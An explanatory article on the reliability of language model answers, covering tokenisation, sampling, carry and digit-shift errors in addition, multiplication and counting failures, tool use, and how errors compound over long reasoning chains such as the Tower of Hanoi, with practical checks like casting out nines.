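# How far to rely on a language model's answer: errors in arithmetic, reasoning and recall, and what they mean for using outputs as evidence

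## What a model's answer is, and what it means to rely on it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces a likely continuation, which products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show to the user as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives. It reports that the leading systems answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do, but still make up information, write faulty code and give misleading advice. The wording of a wrong answer may not reveal the error, so users have to decide how far to rely on each answer. Knowing how the model produced it helps them decide.

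### How an answer comes about

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, or groups of one to three digits. Companies divide text into tokens differently. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of why models make mistakes in addition, GPT-5 receives the number 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, while Google's Gemini 2.5 models seem to receive seven single digits.

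From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next; *Technical foundations of large language models*, an introduction for physicians, defines a generative language model in just this way. A separate and much simpler step picks one token. That token joins the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The name for this is autoregressive generation: writing one token at a time, each chosen in view of all the tokens before it. If $q$ is the question and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of getting that exact answer is

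$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q) = P(x_1 \mid q)\cdot P(x_2 \mid q, x_1)\cdots P(x_n \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}).$$

No factor in that product represents looking the answer up or checking it against the world, so someone has to add any such step. The model also cannot erase a token once it has produced it, though it can write a correction afterwards.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text. Whenever its prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. Nobody enters the rules of addition or a list of capital cities by hand. The model learns them, to the extent that it does, because they help it predict the text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, for example by using people's ratings of its answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since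 January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.

Post-training changes how a model answers as well as how often it is right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The post-trained models were right more often. They also avoided fewer questions, and tended to give a sensible-looking wrong answer where an early model would have given a non-answer. Those models are now out of date, but the 2026 safety report still lists fabricated information among current failures.

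A model's tokens are usually picked partly by chance, in a step called sampling. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.08. Then about eight in a hundred users who give the model that same question will read that the capital is Sydney. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before sampling. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token. This removes most of the variation, but if "Sydney" is the most probable token, every user will get that wrong answer.

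A model's answer is one sample from the many it could give to the same question. Zhou and colleagues describe users who see a model fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then get the right sum after a slight rewording, or after no change at all. Results on very hard problems vary too. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a set of such problems in mathematics, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight in total, so it solved only four both times. (The two runs used different set-ups, so chance may not fully explain the difference.) In July 2026, *Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, found that several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on another of their three runs.

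People often try a model out on only a question or two, which can hide its errors. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, someone who asks it three times will see only correct answers about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

### Three ways of producing an answer

A direct answer comes immediately after the question, without written intermediate steps. If a model answers 17 × 24 this way, it has to determine each token of the result in the computation that produces that token.

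The model can instead write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408. Each step becomes part of the text used to produce the next, so the model can split a problem that is too big for one computation into several smaller ones. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Chat products may show the chain, a summary of it, or nothing.

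Tool use means that a model calls an outside program, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, while it answers. The model writes a request, such as a line of Python. The software around the model runs the line and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. A multiplication done this way is as dependable as Python, but the steps the model does itself can still go wrong. In tests by Bie and colleagues, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code was far better than the others at adding long numbers, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying its result.

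The gap between these ways of working can be larger than the gap between one model and the next. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into small game-like worlds without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% in September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the model was the same both times, but the test software discarded its reasoning after every move for the lower score and let it keep that reasoning for the higher one. Tools have a similar effect. When Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs of 2025 models, the one system with web search had solved 14 problems that no other had. GPT-5, in 32 runs, added only one problem to those the other systems had solved, so web search helped much more than repeated attempts on that set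 of problems.

Published scores do not always make the difference clear. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objected when xAI, Grok's developer, reported results with Python on two school competitions that contestants take by hand. According to the notes under the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, each score is the maximum at any effort setting, and the company's research environment may give slightly different output from ChatGPT.

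To apply a published error figure to an answer, a reader therefore has to know how the tested model produced its answers and how the model produced this one. A figure for direct answers will be too high for a model that ran code, and a figure for a model with code and a search engine will be too low for one that used neither. If the interface shows a program that ran or a list of pages searched, the model used tools. If it shows nothing of the kind, it is safer to assume that the model used none.

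### Relying on an answer

Direct reliance means acting on an output without first doing a check that could have shown it was wrong. A bookkeeper who pastes a model's total into an invoice relies on it directly. If she first checks the total by adding the column in a spreadsheet, she is not relying on it directly, even if the invoice ends up with the same total.

To count as a check, a test must be one that could have shown the answer wrong. Reading an answer over and finding that it sounds right is a check only if a wrong answer would have sounded different, and often it would not. Zhou and colleagues found that people supervising a model's output frequently overlooked its errors on difficult questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites early evidence that AI tools encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

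A reader can take an output into account without relying on it directly. An output is evidence for a claim if the model would be more likely to produce it when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Many outputs easily pass this test, but it would still be unwise to act on them without checking.

### Why skill at hard problems does not carry over

We can't infer from a language model's success at a hard task that it will succeed at easier ones, as results from 2026 clearly show. That inference is often safe with people, so an examiner who has watched a candidate prove a theorem does not go on to test her addition.

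The problems in FrontierMath are original, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours and the hardest take several days. Tier 4 is the most difficult group and has had 43 problems since a revision in June 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it according to OpenAI's own table, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it. Later that month, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that Astra had solved the last problem in the tier. But in February 2026, Bie and colleagues had found that the frontier models they tested made mistakes when adding long numbers, more often as the numbers got longer.

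Some of this contrast comes from the set-ups. Epoch AI's standard procedure allows a model up to a million tokens and unlimited use of Python, and its prompt includes advice to verify the answer before submitting. The addition prompt called for "just the answer". The models differ too: the addition study covered GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some others, all older than Astra. The addition results therefore don't show that the system that solved Tier 4 cannot add, and with Python it can do so in one line. But the Tier 4 score does not establish that it can add without Python, which is what someone reading a sum in a chat reply may be relying on.

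Set-ups do not explain everything, though. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* gave six frontier models, each at its highest effort setting, 85 visual puzzles, such as counting regions or connected pieces in a picture. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 9 of the 85, or 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, despite its strength on reasoning and coding tests. Three people are a small sample, but no plausible correction to their average would close a gap that large.

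The inference works for people because they learn skills in a certain order. As Bie and colleagues point out, people learn arithmetic on the way to higher mathematics. A model acquires each skill to the extent that its training data and post-training support it, with no such order to follow. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that progress is therefore concentrated where training data and measures of success are plentiful, and stalls where they are scarce. Their example is a request for a small web app for practising chess endgames. The leading models of late 2025 wrote hundreds of lines of valid code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with illegal positions. A novice programmer might well have struggled to make the pieces draggable, but would have noticed that the app couldn't be used to practise endgames.

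This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) define it relative to people, who are also uneven, so a model is jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from ours. They convert each of a model's scores to the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the human average, then take the spread of those numbers. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, which gives a spread of 1.50. The spread for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, is 0.91.

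Two tasks are limited evidence, but the example suggests that gaps in models' abilities close over time. The gap on ARC-AGI-1 has closed, with OpenAI listing Astra at 98.5%. Knowing which gaps have closed does little to help a user find those that remain. Mineault and colleagues expect that someone may fix the chess problem before their readers get to it, but they maintain that it will still be hard to predict what models fail at and why.

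In the older models that Zhou and colleagues studied, accuracy fell as questions got harder for people, but they found no level of difficulty low enough that errors stopped. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) orders six sets of mathematics questions from single operations up to high-school problems, and places a model's "reliability frontier" at the hardest set on which it scores 100%. A high score on a hard test shows that a model can solve hard problems, but users can judge where to stop checking only from a perfect or near-perfect score on easy questions, with answers produced in the same way as their own.

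Different kinds of answer need different checks. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish plain failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable under small changes. Judgements are especially prone to this instability, because a model can reach the right verdict from the wrong cue.

| Kind of answer | Example | Typical failure |
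|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The sum of two long numbers | A result of plausible size with wrong digits in it |
| Chain of steps | A proof, a plan, a long derivation | One wrong step, on which the later steps build |
| Recalled fact | A date, a name, a reference | A plausible false statement presented as fact, or no recall when the question runs in the other direction |
| Judgement | Whether a scan shows disease, whether an argument holds | A right answer reached by a cue that stops working elsewhere |

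## Checking a calculation: addition, multiplication and counting

We start with addition because anyone can check the answers and researchers have classified the errors. Bie and colleagues generated 100 random problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 in all. They gave them to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B (a smaller Google model) and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. They used the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They marked leniently, ignoring commas and accepting replies that gave the right sum and then replaced it with a wrong one.

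Without code, most models already made a fair number of errors when adding 20-digit numbers. The authors tried several other prompts and found none that did significantly better. They also report that such systems sometimes get two- or three-digit sums wrong, which matters because few people ever add 20-digit numbers. The most common mistakes can happen in a sum of ordinary length.

### Carry errors and digit shifts

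Take 555555 + 123456. The school method goes from right to left and carries a 1 whenever a column reaches 10.

| Column | Digits | Carry coming in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 6 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 5 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Thousands | 5 + 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Ten-thousands | 5 + 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Hundred-thousands | 5 + 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

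The sum is 679011. The hundreds column totals 10, just enough to produce a carry, and the thousands column totals 9, just too little. A model that misses the carry out of the hundreds writes 678011, and a model that wrongly carries out of the thousands writes 689011. Both are close carry errors, which are wrong carries where a column totals exactly 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues identified them by finding the first digit from the left that differed from the true sum. They counted a close carry error if that digit was one too low and the column to its right totalled 10, or if it was one too high and that column totalled 9.

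A digit-shift error comes from adding the two numbers with one of them moved sideways. If 555555 slips one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. The authors counted an answer as a digit shift when at least its first six digits matched the sum of the two numbers with one of them displaced by up to ten places. (They didn't require the whole answer to match, because models tend to go further wrong as they write. Six digits are enough to make a chance match very unlikely, at about 0.002%.)

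These two kinds of error account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly shifted digits. Some models also produced runaway answers that were at least 50% longer than the true sum and occasionally thousands of digits long, so a reader would probably notice the error.

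A close carry error usually leaves nearly all the digits right, while a digit shift can make the whole number wrong, so the two need different checks. Knowing why models make these particular mistakes helps a reader tell which sums to suspect.

### Where the errors come from

A language model writes the leading digit of a sum first, so to get that digit right it has to account for any carry from columns it hasn't written yet. A person adding on paper starts with the units and knows each carry before writing the digit it affects.

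Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, describe an account of this by Wen and colleagues, who define a quantity called the carry potential. Let $r_1$ be the sum of the two digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry potential is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

and its whole-number part is the carry. For the thousands digit in the example, the columns to the right sum to 9, 10 and 11, so $\Phi = 0.9 + 0.10 + 0.011 = 1.011$ and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that a model holds a slightly noisy version of $\Phi$ and rounds it down. A disturbance of little more than 0.01 would then turn 1.011 into something just under 1. The carry disappears, and the model writes 678011. In tests with ten-digit numbers, they found that errors pile up where $\Phi$ is near a whole number and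 are rare elsewhere.

This fits the errors of the larger models well. A column totals 9 or 10 exactly when the potential it passes to the left lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so a close carry is a place where $\Phi$ is close to 1. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) also supports this. It used a small classifier to read column sums from a model's internal state as the model added three numbers. The classifier was accurate enough to suggest that when the model makes an error, it usually has the column sum right and the carry wrong, although a minority of errors may come from the column sum.

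If noise causes the carry errors, they should occur more or less independently. Bie and colleagues tested this. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, regardless of the others. A sum with $n$ close carries is then right with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the probability of getting exactly $i$ close carries right before the first error is $p(1-p)^i$. Bie and colleagues selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, since roughly a fifth of columns are close. They set $p$ for each model to match its overall error rate, then looked at where the first error occurred. The predictions were often approximately right, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

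To see what this means in practice, take $p = 0.02$ as an illustration. With 15 close carries, the model gets $0.98^{15} \approx 0.74$ of its sums right, counting carry errors only. A six-digit sum has about one close carry, so the model gets about 98% of those right. Someone who tried it on ten six-digit sums would see ten correct answers about 82% of the time, and would probably go away satisfied. (People apply the same formula to whole chains of reasoning, where independence is much harder to defend.)

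Digit shifts seem to depend more on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 use three-digit tokens, and their shifts were most often three places. The Gemini models and Gemma 3 appear to read single digits, and their shifts were typically one place. In each case, the usual shift was the length of one token. GPT-5, which also uses three-digit tokens, was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. Its accuracy therefore rose and fell with length, so a user can't conclude from a correct 60-digit sum that a 59-digit one will be correct.

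Tokens can't fully explain digit-shift errors, though, because the models that read single digits made more of them overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may help, and that mixing long and short ones does the harm. They also cite Singh and Strouse (2024), who made GPT-4 more accurate by inserting separators that forced it to group digits from the right, as people do with commas. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this may not help a current model.

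Addition inside a model doesn't look much like the school method either. According to Bie and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) traced the parts of pretrained models, mainly from Meta's Llama family, that are involved in arithmetic. They found that several independent mechanisms act on the same problem and together rank the right answer highest, though each is flawed. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Bolton and colleagues summarise earlier work on GPT-2-XL and similar models, in which one type of component approximates the size of the answer and another handles remainders, such as whether a number is odd or even. If the parts that estimate size work but the parts that determine exact digits don't, the result is a number of about the right size with a wrong digit.

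Nikankin and colleagues' work on heuristics covers only answers that a model produces in one computation, such as a sum that fits in a single three-digit token, so it doesn't directly explain how a model adds 40-digit numbers. But it suggests that when a model describes the school method in its reply, the description isn't evidence that the model used that method.

### Checking a sum

The best way to check arithmetic on numbers of ordinary length is to redo it on a calculator. Hand checks are for people without a calculator, or for numbers too long for its display. Spreadsheets also have a limit, typically keeping only about 15 significant digits.

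Casting out nines is an old check that suits carry errors well. It works because 10, 100, 1000 and so on all leave remainder 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. In the sum 555555 + 123456, the digits of the first number add up to 30, which reduces to 3 + 0 = 3, and the digits of the second add up to 21, which reduces to 2 + 1 = 3. The answer should therefore reduce to 3 + 3 = 6. The digits of 679011 add up to 24, which reduces to 6 as expected. The digits of 678011 add up to 23, which reduces to 5, so that answer is wrong.

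Casting out nines catches any single missed or extra carry, however long the numbers, because the error changes the answer by a power of ten, which always changes the remainder by 1 when the answer is divided by 9. It misses two carry errors in opposite directions, because their effects on the remainder cancel.

Casting out nines cannot detect a digit shift if the answer has no other error. The digits of 5679006 add up to 33, which reduces to 6, the same as for the right answer. Moving 555555 one place to the left multiplies it by 10, and because 10 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9, the number's remainder stays the same. This holds for a shift of any number of places. Many shifted answers also go wrong further along, and casting out nines will catch most of those, but there is no reason to depend on a second error to reveal the shift.

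Rounding the two numbers and adding them makes the shift easy to detect. They are about 0.56 million and 0.12 million, so the sum should be about 0.68 million, and 5679006 is more than eight times that. Counting digits may not be enough. If 123456 is shifted to the left instead, the result is 1790115, which has seven digits and begins with a 1. The sum of two six-digit numbers can have that form, but the rounded sum shows that this result is too large.

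The size check, in turn, would pass 678011, which is only about 0.15% too small. Someone checking a sum by hand should do both. Together they will still miss a few errors, such as a swap of two neighbouring digits far enough to the right, which leaves the remainder unchanged and hardly affects the size.

### Why multiplication is harder

In addition, a digit of the answer depends on its own column and on one carry, which is usually settled by a column or two to the right. In multiplication it can depend on almost everything. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out the calculation digit by digit. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that $a_0$ is the units digit of $a$. Each column $k$ of the product then has a running total,

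$$t_k = a_0 b_k + a_1 b_{k-1} + \dots + a_k b_0 + r_{k-1}.$$

The total for column $k$, $t_k$, is the sum of the one-digit products that fall in that column (a digit beyond the end of a factor counts as 0) and the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column before. Nothing is carried into the units column. The last digit of $t_k$ is the answer's digit $c_k$, and any digits before it form the carry $r_k$ into the next column. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carry of 1, which is 4. The product is 408.

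When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the units digit requires one single-digit multiplication. The fourth digit from the right requires ten: four in its own column and six in the columns to its right, which may carry into it. The leading digit depends on all sixteen, but the first digits of the two factors usually come close to determining it, so the middle digits are the hard ones.

Bai and colleagues trained two very small models from scratch on the same 80,800 four-by-four-digit multiplication problems. The first model saw only questions and answers. The second also saw the intermediate products and running totals at first, but the researchers removed eight tokens of this working at each stage until none remained. By the end, both models had to answer without writing out any working. The first model got less than 1% of the problems right, and the second got 100%.

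The ordinary model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, later learned the third from the right, and never learned the four in between. About 81% of its individual digits were correct, so its answers would have looked reasonable. It failed on the middle digits because training settled into a state in which the model didn't connect them with all the small products they depend on. The researchers found that the successful model stored those products at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them when needed. They then gave an ordinary model one extra training task, predicting the running total $t_k$ for each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps.

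So models of this type can multiply, but ordinary training doesn't reliably teach them to. It is less clear how far this extends to large models. A 12-layer version failed in the same way as the 2-layer one, but the paper also cites a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning. The pattern of errors still seems useful to a reader. People usually check a product in their heads by multiplying the last digits and estimating the size, which tests the same digits that these small models get right.

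### How often current models get products right

When models must multiply without writing steps or running code, results in 2026 range from nearly perfect to poor. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers, with reasoning switched off and ten solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Correct products, no written steps |
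|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% |

The authors warn against reading their results as a ranking, because they reached the models through an outside service and couldn't control how each provider ran them. They also couldn't supply the opening of the reply for three models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6), which they did for the others to prevent written reasoning. Running conditions can matter a good deal. For example, Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% when they ran it locally.

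Still, the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is too large to be explained by such details alone. It shows that models can get much better at this, so the addition results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 may not describe the models people use now. It also shows that the company's name is a poor guide to how well its next model will calculate. A model that does well at one sort of calculation may also do badly at another. Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the thirteen at multiplication, got only 18.9% on expressions with five to seven nested operations, again without written steps, while GPT-5.5 got 99.8%. Even a model that scores 98.5% on multiplication gets fifteen products in a thousand wrong, and nothing in its output marks which ones they are.

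The wrong products are often very close to the right ones. Bolton and colleagues tested five open models, small enough to run on a laptop, on 16,991 multiplications from one-by-one to three-by-four digits, each given as a bare equation to complete. The models got between 25.0% and 60.8% right. Wrong answers from one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by 1.1% on average, so checking against a rough estimate would miss many of these errors.

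When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the right one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. In the highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one. The Llama and Gemma models didn't show the odd-even match, so it isn't a general rule, and the carry-noise account that fits addition fitted these products worse than a flat line. Still, the model seems to get some properties of the answer right while missing the exact digits, much as the bag of heuristics would suggest.

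Casting out nines also works for products, with the remainders multiplied instead of added. For 4827 × 3916, the digits reduce to 3 and 1, so the product should reduce to 3, as the right answer, 18902532, does. If a model writes 18902552, with a 5 in place of the 3, the error is about 0.0001%, too small for an estimate to show. Casting out nines catches it because the digits reduce to 5. The method misses a single wrong digit only when a 0 is written as a 9 or a 9 as a 0. When several digits are wrong in no particular pattern, it misses about one wrong answer in nine.

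A model can read the numbers in a screenshot or a photograph of a bill correctly and still miscalculate. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) presented 10,000 multiplications as text and as images, and where possible as speech. Models from several companies recognised the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even where they got many of the products wrong. Checking that the model has copied the figures from a bill correctly is therefore sensible, but it does very little to establish that the total is right.

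The same authors measure how hard a product is by multiplying the total number of digits in both factors by the number of those digits that aren't zero. This gives 16 for 47 × 36 and 12 for 47 × 60. Accuracy fell steeply as the score rose, and was often close to zero above 100, the score for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Two four-digit numbers without zeros score 64, and GPT-5.5 nearly always multiplied such numbers correctly, so the score at which accuracy collapses must differ from model to model. The measure is more useful for comparing two products given to the same model, where the one with more non-zero digits deserves the closer check.

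### Counting

Writing out the steps helps much less with counting than with adding, even though counting looks easier. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. With tools off, they increased the length until the model was wrong at least half the time. The median model got to 50 items and the best to 627. Claude Fable 5, one of the newer models, was right at nearly every length up to 317, after which its accuracy fell sharply over a narrow range of lengths.

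Across release years, the median limit rose only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text the models could take in grew about 80-fold. The limit also depends on details a person would ignore. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in the limit was zero. Individual models gained or lost a lot. Dai and Fan's explanation is that written notes help only when the model can tie each note to a place in the text. A running total in a multiplication belongs to a particular column, but a note such as "40 so far" in a row of identical letters doesn't show which letter was the fortieth.

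Beyond the limit, many wrong answers are out by a few items. Others are out by a round number, often exactly 100, or are themselves round numbers that a model often gives whatever the true count. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors when it answered in ordinary figures, and 32 of those answers were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was right throughout the test. The authors checked whether the model was losing the hundred as it wrote the number down by having it answer in English words and in separated digits, and the same error kept appearing. They couldn't rule out a slip in the model's reasoning text.

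Checking whether a count's last digits look right, which many people would try first, won't catch an error of exactly 100. If the items should come in pairs or rows of ten, a count that is 100 short will still divide evenly. A suspiciously round count is worth rechecking, but a count such as 283 isn't more reliable just because it isn't round.

Dai and Fan acknowledge that rows of identical items are artificial, but counting the customers from Leeds in a list may be no easier. When Dai and Fan mixed the target item with others, accuracy in six open models that had to answer immediately dropped to between 10% and 48%, at counts the same models handled comfortably when all the items were alike.

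Asking for a numbered list of the customers from Leeds is better than asking for a total, because each item gets its own number and the user can compare the list with the source. The user will still miss any customer the model left out unless they check for omissions. This method may not work at all for very long rows of similar items. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy such a row, both copied it perfectly up to a few hundred items and then began to make mistakes. The filter in a spreadsheet or the search box in a text editor will give the exact number in seconds.

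The best-known failure of this kind is miscounting the letters in a word, such as the three r's in "strawberry". Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, shows that tokens, which are often blamed, can't fully explain it. A model that receives "straw" and "berry" as units doesn't receive the separate letters, but because there are only finitely many tokens, it could in principle learn the number of r's in each one and add them up. Boman cites a study by Fu and colleagues which found that errors were associated with longer words, more tokens and repeated letters, but had little to do with how common the word was. A reader can check any answer by writing the word out and counting.

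### When the model runs code

In the addition test, only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did not become significantly less accurate as length increased. It usually wrote a short Python script, and Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (Ben Slama and Armetta, 2026) reports a similar result for multiplication. When a model passed simple problems to an outside program, it often got every one right, but it had more difficulty when one call had to be nested inside another.

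The errors that Bie and colleagues still saw with code execution happened either because the model didn't run any code or because it ran the code, got the right result and copied it wrongly into the reply. If the interface shows no script, the answer needs the same checks as any other sum. If it shows one, the reader should compare the numbers in the script with those in the question, then take the result from the program's output rather than from the model's reply.

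## Checking a chain of steps: how errors accumulate in long reasoning

A model that rarely makes a mistake in any one step may still get most long proofs, schedules or algebra problems wrong. A short formula gives a rough estimate of when this happens.

### How the chance of success falls with length

Let $e_i$ be the probability that a model gets step $i$ wrong when it has got all the earlier steps right. The probability that all $L$ steps are right is then

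$$P = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_L).$$

If the error rate is the same number $e$ at every step, this takes the same form as the formula for carry errors,

$$P = (1-e)^L,$$

which is close to $\exp(-eL)$ when $e$ is small. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, apply this formula to puzzles whose solutions grow at different speeds. The fastest-growing is the Tower of Hanoi.

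The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of $n$ disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This means the player has to move the top $n-1$ disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the other $n-1$ on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

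| Disks | Moves | Success at $e = 0.01$ | Success at $e = 0.001$ | Success at $e = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 99% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically never | practically never | 72% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically never | practically never | 0.003% |

A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right solves 10 disks only about a third of the time. The models in the last two columns have similar success rates on 5 disks (97% and 99.97%), but on 15 disks the more accurate one solves most puzzles and the other solves none. Someone who tested them only on 5 disks might wrongly conclude that they were equally good. With an error rate of $e$ per move, success drops to one half at about $0.69/e$ moves, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can get through chains about ten times as long.

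The simple formula depends on three assumptions, which are often false. One is that every step is equally likely to go wrong. If error rates differ between steps, using their average in the formula overestimates the chance of success. Suppose a model always gets the same step of a 195-step task wrong and all the others right. Its average error rate is about 0.5%, so the formula gives a 37% chance of success, when the real chance is zero.

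Assuming that errors are independent biases the estimate the other way. A model that misunderstands a rule may make many errors in one chain and none in another. If the error rate per move is 0.002 on half of all 10-disk puzzles and zero on the other half, the average is still 0.001, but the model solves 56% of the puzzles instead of 36%.

The formula also ignores the possibility that a reasoning model may notice a mistake and go back to correct it. If the model corrected nine errors in ten before they affected the result, the effective error rate would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001, and it would solve the 10-disk puzzle about 90% of the time. The formula therefore helps explain why length matters, but it is a poor way to predict how a particular model will do on a particular task.

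### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known experiment on long chains comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used four puzzles whose size could be increased without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

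They mainly compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens and no tools. A simulator checked every move.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse, though the reasoning models could handle larger puzzles before this happened. The reasoning models' chains of thought grew longer with puzzle size, but became shorter near the collapse, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

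On the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move can produce a sudden drop in success, so a "collapse" doesn't necessarily mean that a model has hit a barrier. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19%, 3% and 0.1% as further disks are added. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with 8 disks and, according to Shojaee and colleagues, collapsed at 9. If its error rate per move stayed the same, it should solve about 3% with 9 disks, and would have a fair chance of solving none in 25 attempts.

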